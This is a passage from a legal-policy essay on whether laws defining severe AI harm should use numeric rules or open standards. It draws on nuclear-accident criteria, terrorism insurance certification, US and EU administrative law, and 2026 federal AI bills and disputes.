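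Congress defined an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" with a standard. An accident qualifies if the release of radioactive material or the radiation beyond the plant is "substantial", and if the accident has caused, or will probably cause, "substantial" damage to people or property there. Congress also told the regulator to write criteria for applying the definition, and it wrote numerical ones for both parts. They are still in force, in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*.

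Criterion I concerns radiation. An accident meets it if someone outside the plant received, or could have received, a dose above a listed level, such as 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid. It can also meet it by contaminating at least 100 square meters of property beyond a set level. Criterion II concerns damage, and any one of these findings is enough:

- Within 30 days, five or more people outside the plant die or go to hospital with objective clinical evidence of physical injury from the radioactive or other hazardous properties of the nuclear material.
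- One person suffers $2.5 million or more in damage, or everyone together suffers $5 million or more.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more in damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered heavy damage and began to release radioactive material. The governor advised some residents to leave. In July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began considering whether the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A staff panel collected data and held a hearing in Harrisburg, and the public sent in comments. By regulation, an accident counts as not extraordinary unless the commission decides otherwise within 90 days of its first notice or extends the time. The commission extended the deadline repeatedly. *Determination of Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (1980) moved it to March 14, 1980, and a second commission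 notice moved it to April 18.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced its decision on April 16, about nine months after it had started. Its *Determination* (1980) explained that the accident was "extraordinary" in the ordinary sense but not the legal one, because it hadn't met Criterion I.

The staff deliberately estimated the doses on the high side. In one calculation, they imagined a person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest throughout the accident. Even their upper estimates were mostly 4 to 25 times lower than the thresholds. The highest dose that any real person received was probably around 0.075 rem, while the threshold for the whole body is 20 rem. The gap was so wide that the commission could confidently decide whether the doses met the thresholds despite large errors in the measurements.

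The 30 rem threshold was precise, but it didn't settle every dispute, because someone still had to choose the hypothetical person whose dose would be compared with it. Lawyers for local residents argued that a child who stayed downwind at the edge of the site during all 43 days of iodine releases could have received a thyroid dose above the threshold. The commission rejected this scenario as unrealistic. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides what kind of attacker might misuse its model.

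The commission also had to decide when the accident ended. It accepted the staff's view that the accident lasted until May 9, 1979, and that any later release above the normal limits would be a separate incident. A court would have to make the same kind of decision about what counts as a "single incident" under SB 53.

The commission treated its thresholds as "a guide" to what "substantial" means, rather than as strict limits, because estimates of radiation always contain errors. It would have found Criterion I met if reasonable calculations had produced figures in the criterion's basic range, which for doses to people meant tens of rem. An agency can therefore apply exact numbers somewhat like a standard, though the commission insisted that it didn't have unlimited discretion.

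The damage criterion was much harder to apply, although its figures look just as exact. Residents were suing over mental suffering, falling property values and lost business, and the commission thought that only long litigation could establish what these were worth. It also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation. It concluded that an explicit finding on Criterion II was "almost impossible to reach", and didn't make one because the accident had already failed to meet Criterion I.

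In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing estimates of financial damage with counts that officials could make soon after an accident, such as how many people had to evacuate or lost their jobs. It withdrew the proposal in *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), partly because it had come to believe that experts could estimate financial damage accurately and in good time. By then, payments for damages and expenses after Three Mile Island had exceeded $70 million, more than 14 times the $5 million threshold. Most of the money was for evacuation costs. The regulation counts losses from appropriate protective measures as damage, so the accident may have met one of the financial tests that the commission had found hard to apply.

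A financial threshold for AI harm could be just as difficult to apply. Binance's losses were unusually easy to value because cryptocurrencies have market prices. If a cyberattack cut off a city's electricity for a week, a court would have to value spoiled goods, damaged machines and perhaps lost business. Lawmakers could make the decision cheaper by choosing a measure that officials can count quickly, such as the number of households without power, but that number might not reflect the harm they care about.

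The radiation test was easier partly because instruments around the plant had recorded much of what the commission needed to know. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a log of what users asked and what the model did. Such logs could make it far cheaper to prove what a model contributed, if the company keeps them and attackers don't delete them.

The commission's decision also did not settle who would receive compensation. Even if the commission had ruled in their favor, residents would have had to prove their injuries, the amount of their losses and the link to the accident. Congress had removed the need to prove negligence but left causation to the courts. SB 53 goes less far, because a finding that a harm resulted from a catastrophic risk does not make it easier for victims to get compensation.

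### Why precedent will grow slowly

Precedent could make open phrases such as "materially contribute" easier to interpret, but courts are unlikely to set much of it soon under the state AI laws. The oldest of these laws, California's, has been in force for less than a year.

Few people can bring a case. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's act has no express bar, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. Thousands of injured people and their lawyers bring ordinary accident cases to court, but a handful of state officials, who have other laws to enforce, will decide which disputes under these acts a court hears.

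The violations that enforcers can pursue mostly concern documents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that a large developer can be penalized under the Illinois law for failing to publish or send a required document, undergo an audit or report a critical safety incident. A court can usually tell whether a company has published a framework without deciding what counts as a catastrophic risk. It might have to interpret that definition only in some cases, such as one over a missing incident report.

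The maximum penalties of $1 million to $3 million also give companies little reason to contest a case until a court rules. Illinois adds $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement, and New York has a similar structure. A company that would have to spend $2 million on experts to contest a $1 million penalty will usually prefer to settle, and may prefer it even more if a judgment could help victims sue for much larger sums under other laws. A settlement can end the dispute without a ruling on what the definition means, so the next company learns little from it.

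The invented figures in the earlier comparison of rules and standards imply about one case every ten years. If two cases in three settle, a court issues a ruling about once every 30 years. If each ruling clarifies one of the definition's ten or so open phrases, the courts will need about 300 years to clarify them all. More cases or broader rulings would shorten this considerably, but courts would have to clarify the phrases many times faster before developers could rely on precedent.

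Nuclear law has changed slowly even though a federal agency is devoted to the subject. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed its criteria in 2000, they were 32 years old, and the commission still drew on practical experience from Three Mile Island. But it had at least published its reasoning about that accident, including the scenarios it had rejected, and anyone applying the criteria to another accident can read that reasoning.

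California's incident reports won't build up a public record of this kind. The state's reporting form must include a question about why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, so each report should contain a short argument about the definition. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year from January 2027. Developers might learn from it how many incidents the office reviewed, but probably not why one company reported an event and another didn't.

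Whistleblowers may bring some of the first informative cases. WSGR Data Advisor notes that California lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their attorney's fees, and that Connecticut has adopted comparable protections, with a ban on retaliation that took effect in October 2026. An employee who was fired after warning about a model has a personal reason to sue, even if the attorney general has no interest in the case. A court might decide only that the employee had good grounds for concern, without ruling on whether the risk met the definition. Even so, its decision would show other companies which kinds of evidence judges take seriously.

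Courts could also borrow from accident law, where judges have long decided whether one of several causes contributed enough to an injury. This might help with interpreting "materially contribute", but hardly at all with "expert-level assistance", which has no comparable legal history.

In Illinois, auditors may end up interpreting the law more often than judges. Large developers must publish a redacted copy of each annual audit report, which has to explain any material failure to comply. Five large developers would publish five reports a year, and courts are likely to issue far fewer rulings. The auditors' interpretations won't bind a court, and auditors have some reason to accept a lenient reading of an unclear phrase because the developers choose and pay them.

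## Who gets to decide what counts as severe?

Auditors, judges, agency officials and the developers themselves may all interpret a definition of severe harm. The choice between a rule and a standard affects which of them has the most say.

The people who write a rule make the main decision about what counts as severe, while a standard leaves that decision to whoever applies it. California's legislature chose a threshold of 50 people, so a risk of 40 deaths does not trigger the planning duties, and a judge who finds 40 deaths appalling can't change that. The EU's legislators wrote "significant" instead, so officials and judges will decide whether 40 deaths qualify.

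People who want to limit officials' discretion worry first about abuse. An official who can block any model that poses a "significant" risk may be able to make a company drop a lawsuit or stop criticizing the government just by hinting at a block. Officials also respond to public mood, so they may overreact after a frightening incident and ignore the risks of a popular product that is about to launch. Even honest officials can disagree about what is significant, so they may treat two companies with equally dangerous models differently.

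The case for letting officials decide is that they know more than legislators do. An agency can read incident reports from every developer and may have classified intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon. It can also respond to dangers that the law doesn't list. A legislature that wrote its definition around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control might not have thought of a model that causes a run on the banks.

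Officials still have discretion under a numeric threshold, because they choose which cases to pursue. If 12 of 15 frontier models exceed the threshold, an official can pick almost any developer to punish and cite the number as justification. Police have the same power on a road where the limit is 55 and everyone drives at 60. If only one model exceeds the threshold, the official has no case against any other developer. A threshold therefore protects companies from selective enforcement only if few models exceed it, and lowering it to catch more dangers also gives officials more targets.

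Kaplow treats the choice of institution as partly separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A legislature, an agency or a court can each give a law its content before people act or afterwards:

| | Before people act | After people act |
|---|---|---|
| **Legislature** | California's 50-person threshold | A special law to compensate the victims of one disaster |
| **Agency** | The nuclear regulator's numerical criteria for an extraordinary accident | A finding that a particular attack was terrorism |
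| **Court** | Holmes's precedent that drivers must stop at railroad crossings | A verdict on whether one driver was careful |

Someone who distrusts an agency can ask for a different decision-maker instead of a numerical threshold. But the choice of who decides is only partly separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. Legislatures rarely decide individual cases, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person or company by statute. If Congress writes a standard, an agency or a court will therefore almost always decide what it means.

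### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two AI models without any definition of severe harm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control laws, which normally govern transfers of sensitive technology.

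Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The government let a small group of vetted users access Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic cooperated and did not sue, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The episode fits the case for closely limiting officials' discretion. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Anthropic said that the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. If that is true, the government treated one developer differently from its competitors. Outsiders can't check, because they don't know what the government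 thought the danger was or how severe it had to be to justify the order.

Anthropic had another conflict with the administration when the Pentagon blacklisted it. A court struck down the blacklisting, as Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes. Judges can correct such decisions, but a company may lose customers while it waits for a ruling.

The same events can also support letting the government act quickly. If it had been right about the danger, it would have acted within days, before the models could do much harm. A legislature could keep that speed and still require the secretary to publish reasons and defend them in court soon afterwards.

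### A number that limits the government

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make blocking a model much harder. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. The 37-page draft was last edited on September 29, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). It doesn't name Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Politico that it represents the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework. The company published that framework in June with a call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026).

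The draft allows the government to block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk above California's figures, from one of three listed sources. The procedure has several steps:

1. Outside evaluators, who register with the Commerce Department, assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. The developer may pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
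3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it must present its own evidence to a judge of the federal district court in Washington.
4. The judge can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

No other department or agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Under SB 53, a developer has to work out whether a risk is catastrophic, whereas under the draft the government has to prove it. Every unclear phrase in the draft's definition therefore makes the government's case harder to prove. This gives a developer a reason to welcome words such as "imminent" there, even though it would find them troublesome in a planning duty.

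TechSpot mocks the threshold because a model that would do $999 million of damage and kill 49 people would stay on the market. That is a fair example of an underinclusive rule. The gap matters more here than in a planning duty because a company can voluntarily plan for a risk of 49 deaths, but Commerce could not use this procedure to block a model over that risk.

The word "imminent" could exclude much larger risks. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of contributing, within the next three years, to an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths, a hundred times the threshold. A judge could still decide that the epidemic is not imminent, because it will probably never happen and may be years away.

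### Objections to the draft

Many AI safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim (2026) sets out their main complaints in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm to the public if the model stays available.

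A calculation with invented figures shows why this omission matters. Suppose that a 45-day suspension would cost the developer and its users $400 million, and would prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. Blocking the model is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.4 percent, because 0.4 percent of $100 billion is $400 million. At 5 percent, the expected damage is $5 billion, more than 12 times the cost of the suspension. A judge who weighed only the cost of the order would count the $400 million and ignore the expected damage. A judge who took "imminent" to mean "more likely than not" would refuse to block any model whose chance of disaster was between 0.4 and 50 percent.

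The calculation also shows why an independent judge is useful. If Commerce claimed for political reasons that the chance was 5 percent when it was really 0.1 percent, the suspension would cost $400 million to prevent $100 million of expected damage. A judge who examined the estimate instead of simply believing Commerce could stop this, even without a high threshold. The draft combines independent review with a demanding test, but the fear of abuse justifies the review much better than the test.

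Critics also object that the draft would make the law hard to update. Hashim writes that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then tighten the rules.

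Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the thresholds came directly from California law, that they wouldn't release companies from liability, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also promised clearer wording on which powers the states would keep. Anthropic told lawmakers that its language on state laws had not been precise enough, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

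California's use of a figure doesn't justify using it for a different purpose. The state legislature set a threshold of 50 people to determine when a company must write a plan. It had no reason to ask whether the government should be powerless to stop a model that threatens fewer people.

Cimino compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers to workers, but that comparison doesn't help the draft much. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Department can ask a federal court to stop work that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. One likely death is enough. The judge can also issue a temporary order of up to five days before hearing from the employer.

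Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because workplace dangers are ordinary and regulators can weigh the harms against the benefits, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He adds that the temporary order already effectively lets the government stop the work first and argue later. He wants the government to be able to take down an AI model in the same way and defend the decision in court afterwards. He accepts that officials could abuse this power, especially by threatening to use it. But he thinks the government already has it in practice, as the order against Fable 5 showed, and that a formal procedure with quick access to a court would be better than an improvised one.

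It is unclear whether the draft would prevent another such order. It bars other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino says it doesn't replace export controls or other national security powers. The June order formally restricted only foreign nationals, but the models went offline for everyone because Anthropic couldn't separate those users from the rest. If the government could issue a similar order again, officials who couldn't prove an imminent risk of 50 deaths would have an easier way to take a model offline. The threshold would then mainly limit officials who chose to use the new procedure.

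Hashim explains the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the protection is a good idea. A developer that has suffered from unexplained orders has learned something about official discretion, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping its models on sale.

### "Reasonable" precautions

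A month before the leak, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating almost the opposite arrangement, a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Rozen (2026) reported on September 11, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks".

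Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in the Reuters article *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

The duty would be a standard, and the commerce secretary would be the first to apply it. This would let the secretary ask for more precautions as models became more dangerous or precautions became cheaper, without waiting for Congress. It would also let the secretary accept one company's precautions and reject similar ones from a competitor.

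The negotiators also considered a power to block unsafe models. Companies would be able to challenge a block in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. Whether the court rules before or after a block takes effect matters as much as the wording of the test, because it changes who is harmed while the court decides, even if the judge applies the same definition. Suppose a court takes three weeks to decide. If Commerce must win in court first, as in Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model stays available for those three weeks. If Commerce can act first, a harmless model is unavailable for three weeks.

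The senators may not have agreed about what was catastrophic either. Cruz said the legislation would address biological or nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, also wanted national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks. These statements don't reveal the text under negotiation, but a duty that covers cyberattacks would apply to many more models and incidents than one that doesn't.

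Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said the committee could not consider a bill until the session after the November election. President Trump had already suggested that new legislation was unnecessary because existing authorities were adequate. As of early December, neither the duty of care nor Anthropic's draft had become law.

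### Other federal bills

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors. It began as part of a longer discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The bill gives much more of the decision to an agency. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary of commerce would write rules on what developers' safety frameworks must contain and license the organizations that check them. The official could also adjust the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. Legislators would set the outline, and the agency would fill in much of the detail. The bill is a good example of Kaplow's point because the agency would have wide discretion over the content of the law, but developers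 could still read most of that content before they had to comply.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". "Impending" means nearly the same as "imminent", so a developer can't tell from this definition whether a disaster that may be six months away qualifies. An agency or a court would have to decide.

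Some proposals in Congress avoid the question of severity. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for developers who ignore the ban. Such a ban depends on what a system can do rather than on a forecast of deaths, but someone still has to decide what counts as superintelligent. In October, a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits for damages need no threshold because courts can award more for greater harm. On the same day, Cantwell published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks.

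By mid-September, Senators John Kennedy and Josh Hawley had bills of their own, and Kennedy's was for an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of these bills to move soon.

Many of these plans involve the Commerce Department, as did an earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office there. One reason is the expertise of the government's in-house AI safety researchers, who work for the department. But its secretary is a political appointee, and the department issued the unexplained order against Fable 5. If Congress wants to rely on the researchers, it must also decide how much to trust the secretary, unless it separates the two, for example by letting the researchers publish their own findings.

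### How the Treasury certifies terrorism

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act gives an official almost complete discretion to decide which events above a numeric floor it covers. Congress passed the act in 2002, after insurers had begun to exclude terrorism from their policies, and the government agreed to share insurers' losses from very large attacks.

The act gives that decision to the Treasury secretary, who must consult the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The secretary can certify an event as an act of terrorism if it was violent or dangerous, caused damage in the United States, and formed part of an effort to coerce civilians or influence the government. Nobody can challenge the decision in court, and the secretary can't delegate it.

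The one numerical limit on this power is that the secretary can't certify an attack unless property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million. A separate threshold, now $200 million, determines when the government starts to pay.

The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terror the next day, but the Treasury never certified it as one under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The Congressional Research Service explained that losses in the types of insurance the law covers had not reached the $5 million required for certification. The law doesn't cover health insurance, which paid for much of the victims' treatment.

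The floor worked as a rule should, because even a secretary under intense political pressure could not have certified the attack. But it did not measure what most people mean by severity. Hundreds of injuries barely counted, while a fire in an empty warehouse could have met the threshold. That makes sense in a law about insurers' solvency, but it shows the danger of borrowing a number from a law with a different purpose.

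If the secretary had certified the bombing, some victims could have been worse off. Many businesses had declined terrorism coverage, and their policies excluded losses from certified attacks, so insurers could have refused some of their claims. An official who decides how severe an event was may therefore face pressure from both sides, even when everyone agrees about what happened.

The act originally set no deadline for certification. In 2015 Congress told the Treasury to write rules for the process, including any timeline. Under a standard, people may have to wait for an answer as well as guess at it, and a deadline shortens the wait without making the law's content more definite. Nuclear law also bars courts from reviewing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision on whether an accident was extraordinary, but the commission must at least use criteria it published in advance.

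### What American courts allow

Congress can't give an agency unlimited power to decide what is severe. Under the nondelegation doctrine, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This limit is weak in practice, since the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A law that required an agency to prevent significant harm to public safety from AI would probably survive too.

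The Court has also rejected the claim that Congress must set a numerical limit when it delegates power to an agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers argued that Congress could not let an agency raise money for telephone and internet subsidies without such a limit on the amount. The Court replied that a number could be too high to restrain anyone, and that words could restrain an agency tightly. Likewise, a severity threshold of one death would hardly limit an agency's power to block AI models, but requiring the agency to show that no safeguard could reduce the risk might limit it a great deal.

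Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

Suppose Congress enacted the EU's word "significant" and Commerce announced that it would treat any risk of more than 20 deaths as significant. Under the old doctrine, a court would have asked whether 20 was a reasonable interpretation. A court now looking for the word's best meaning would be unlikely to arrive at 20 or any other number. It could reject the threshold, and developers who had planned around it would have to redo their plans.

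*Loper Bright* leaves Congress a way to avoid this. A statute can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and a court then checks mainly whether the agency stayed within that power and explained its choice. The Supreme Court also said that Congress may leave an agency room by using flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable." The Senate's duty of care would use one of those words, so it might give the commerce secretary more freedom than a law that banned "catastrophic" risks without defining the term.

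The decision concerns the meaning of statutes, not the facts of a case. Courts that review an agency's action usually still defer to its findings on technical questions, such as how much a model helps someone make a pathogen. Anthropic's draft goes further by telling the judge to decide every question without deference. Judges normally decide the facts when they hear a request for an injunction, so this is a smaller change than it may sound. But the government's AI experts would be witnesses, and the judge would decide the questions they testify about.

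*Loper Bright* also applies only to federal law, so it doesn't determine how much weight California's courts should give a state agency's reading of SB 53.

### The European Commission's position

The European Commission can't settle the meaning of "systemic risk" either. Its guidelines on serious incidents describe how it will enforce the AI Act, but they don't bind companies or courts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The same is true of the Code of Practice, which is formally voluntary. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means, much as courts do in American law after *Loper Bright*.

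The Commission still has a stronger position in practice than Commerce would have under Anthropic's draft. It writes the guidance, evaluates the models and enforces their providers' duties. It can fine a provider that refuses a measure it has requested, without first persuading a judge that the risk is systemic. The provider can then challenge the decision in court, but the decision applies in the meantime unless the court suspends it. European courts tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical assessments and to intervene when it has made a manifest error.

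Companies therefore have good reason to follow guidelines that don't bind them. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice, and that it will give them "increased trust". A developer that disagreed with the Commission's reading of "systemic risk" might be right in law, but it would have to risk a fine and pay for years of litigation to get a court to decide.

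The EU's treaties also limit delegation, by reserving the essential elements of a law to the legislature and allowing the Commission to change only the rest. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold that helps determine which models the Act covers, but not the definition of systemic risk. The Commission can influence that definition only by interpreting it, and vaguer wording gives it more influence.

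## Which style fits AI harms, now and as capabilities change?

A severity definition fits well if it covers all the harms its purpose calls for and no others. California's definition can be underinclusive, and arguably overinclusive too. If a frontier model gave a gang expert help with a fleet of armed drones and the gang used them to kill 300 people, the definition would miss the attack, because drones aren't among the statute's four classes of weapon and humans directed the attack throughout. If an unsupervised model hacked a stadium's fire alarm and 51 people broke bones in the rush for the exits, the definition would cover the event, provided broken bones count as serious injuries, though few people would call it a catastrophe.

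Kaplow thinks that critics of rules, who often conclude from such cases that a standard would fit better, are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. If a court would weigh five factors under a standard, a legislature could in principle write a rule that gives the same five factors the same weight, and the two laws would then cover the same cases. The poor fit comes from the rule's simplicity. California could cover the drones without making its law vaguer by adding them to its list of weapons.

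Kaplow also explains that rules tend to be simple because whoever writes a rule has to provide for every situation in advance, including many that will never occur, while a court only has to deal with the cases that reach it. Standards may therefore fit better in practice when situations vary a lot.

But a standard fits only as well as people apply it and predict how it will be applied. If a developer wrongly expects the European Commission to ignore a risk of 30 deaths, the developer will leave that risk out of its plans, and the term "systemic risk" will have been underinclusive in effect.

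### What the numbers imply

California's two thresholds imply an exchange rate between people and property. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person.

US agencies use a similar figure, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the value the US Department of Transportation adopted for 2024.

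At $13.7 million per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million, and 73 deaths to $1 billion. The casualty threshold is therefore somewhat lower than the financial one, which suits a law mainly concerned with lives. The legislature may not have intended this, since both thresholds are round numbers and it may never have compared them.

The exchange rate makes less sense for injuries, because SB 53 counts a serious injury as much as a death. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.4 million. It values even a "critical" injury, two grades higher, at 59.3 percent, or about $8.1 million. The table below applies these values to single incidents that meet all of the definition's other conditions.

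| Incident | Harm at the department's values | Above California's thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| 51 serious injuries, no property damage | $73 million | Yes |
| 50 deaths, no property damage | $685 million | No |
| 51 deaths, no property damage | $699 million | Yes |
| $1.01 billion in property damage, nobody hurt | $1.01 billion | Yes |
| 49 deaths and $990 million in property damage | $1.66 billion | No |

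The last incident does more than 22 times as much harm as the first, but only the first is above a threshold.

A legislature could fix this without adopting a standard. It could divide the casualties by 50 and the damage by $1 billion, add the results, and set the threshold at 1. The incident with 49 deaths would score 0.98 for deaths and 0.99 for damage, for a total of 1.97. If each serious injury counted as a tenth of a death, the 51 injuries would score only about 0.1. This rule is more complex, but lawmakers would still have settled its content in advance.

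A more refined formula would help less with planning than with judging an incident that has already happened. A risk team that can't tell whether an attack would hurt 30 people or 3,000 won't learn much from it.

Whether a harm meets the financial threshold also depends on where it occurs. If a cyberattack burned down 10,000 houses worth $400,000 each, it would do $4 billion of damage. If the houses were worth $20,000 each, the damage would be $200 million, well below the threshold, although just as many families would be homeless. Discussing the figures in Anthropic's early policy, Kasirzadeh asks what principles should guide how human life is valued across regions, and warns that different standards could cause conflict between countries. California's casualty count avoids part of this problem, because a death counts the same everywhere.

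None of these figures helps a developer decide which of two catastrophic risks to deal with first. Suppose one model has a 1-in-100 chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, and another is almost certain to contribute to 51. The expected death tolls are 100 and about 51. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would start with the first model, but the order would reverse if the first model's chance were 1 in 1,000. Others might give extra weight to very large disasters because societies recover from them less easily.

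SB 53 puts both risks in the same class if both are material, and lets the company set priorities in its safety framework. Under the EU's definition, officials must at least combine probability with severity, though it doesn't explain how. The lack of ranking is only a modest objection to California's definition, because a law can use one test to decide which risks a company must plan for and let the company's plan decide which to address first.

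### Do standards age better?

A definition of severe AI harm that fits today may not fit in five years. Ehrlich and Posner counted obsolescence among the drawbacks of precise rules, and many lawyers have since treated flexibility as the main advantage of standards. In 1901, Connecticut limited motor vehicles in its cities to 12 miles per hour, which soon looked absurdly low. A ban on unreasonable speed could have stayed in force as cars and roads improved.

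Kaplow replies that lawmakers choose how easy a law is to change. They can let an agency revise a number every year, or put a vague phrase in a constitution that is very hard to amend. A standard keeps up with events only if somebody works out its content afresh, and that repeated work makes standards expensive. If courts follow their old decisions instead, their precedents can become as outdated as any statute. A court can't replace an outdated precedent until someone brings a suitable case, and under the state AI laws that could take many years.

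In *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (2007), Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi formally analyze how specific laws should be, treating specificity as a matter of degree. More specific laws take more effort to write and less to apply, but they lose their value sooner when conditions change. Their main result is that lawmakers should write less specific laws where they expect faster change.

A simplified version of the reasoning shows why. Let *s* be how specific the law is, *B*(*s*) what its specificity saves each year, and *C*(*s*) what it costs to write. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which lawmakers discount future savings, and *d* the yearly rate at which laws of this kind become obsolete. The law's net value is then

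*B*(*s*)/(*r* + *d*) − *C*(*s*)

Lawmakers should keep adding detail until *B*′(*s*) = (*r* + *d*)*C*′(*s*), where *B*′ is the extra yearly saving from a little more detail and *C*′ is the extra cost of drafting it. When *d* is higher, each addition has to save more per year to be worth writing, so lawmakers should stop sooner.

In the invented example of five large developers, a rule costs an extra $5 million and saves $32,000 in each of 100 consultations a year, or $3.2 million a year. Ignoring discounting, it pays for itself if it lasts about 19 months. If it saves only $5,000 per consultation, it has to last ten years. AI has changed enough in the past 19 months that lasting even that long would be hard for some rules, and almost no rule about what models can do would last ten years.

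An outdated rule can also do harm, because a company that has checked every item on an old list of dangers may stop looking for new ones. The simplified formula leaves this out, so it understates the case for less specific wording in a fast-changing field.

But lawmakers can choose different levels of detail for different parts of a definition. Fon and Parisi's result depends on how fast conditions change, and changes in AI affect some parts of a severity definition far more than others.

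### What will go out of date?

The death threshold is the most durable part of California's definition because fifty-one deaths will be as bad in 2040 as they are now, whatever kind of AI contributes to them. A legislature might later want to cover smaller disasters, but new AI models alone wouldn't be a reason to change the threshold.

However, more models may come to pose a material risk of 50 deaths. If nearly every new model did, the threshold would no longer distinguish unusual ones. A planning duty would still make sense, since more companies would have disasters to plan for. But this could be a serious problem for a power to block models, because it would encourage selective enforcement.

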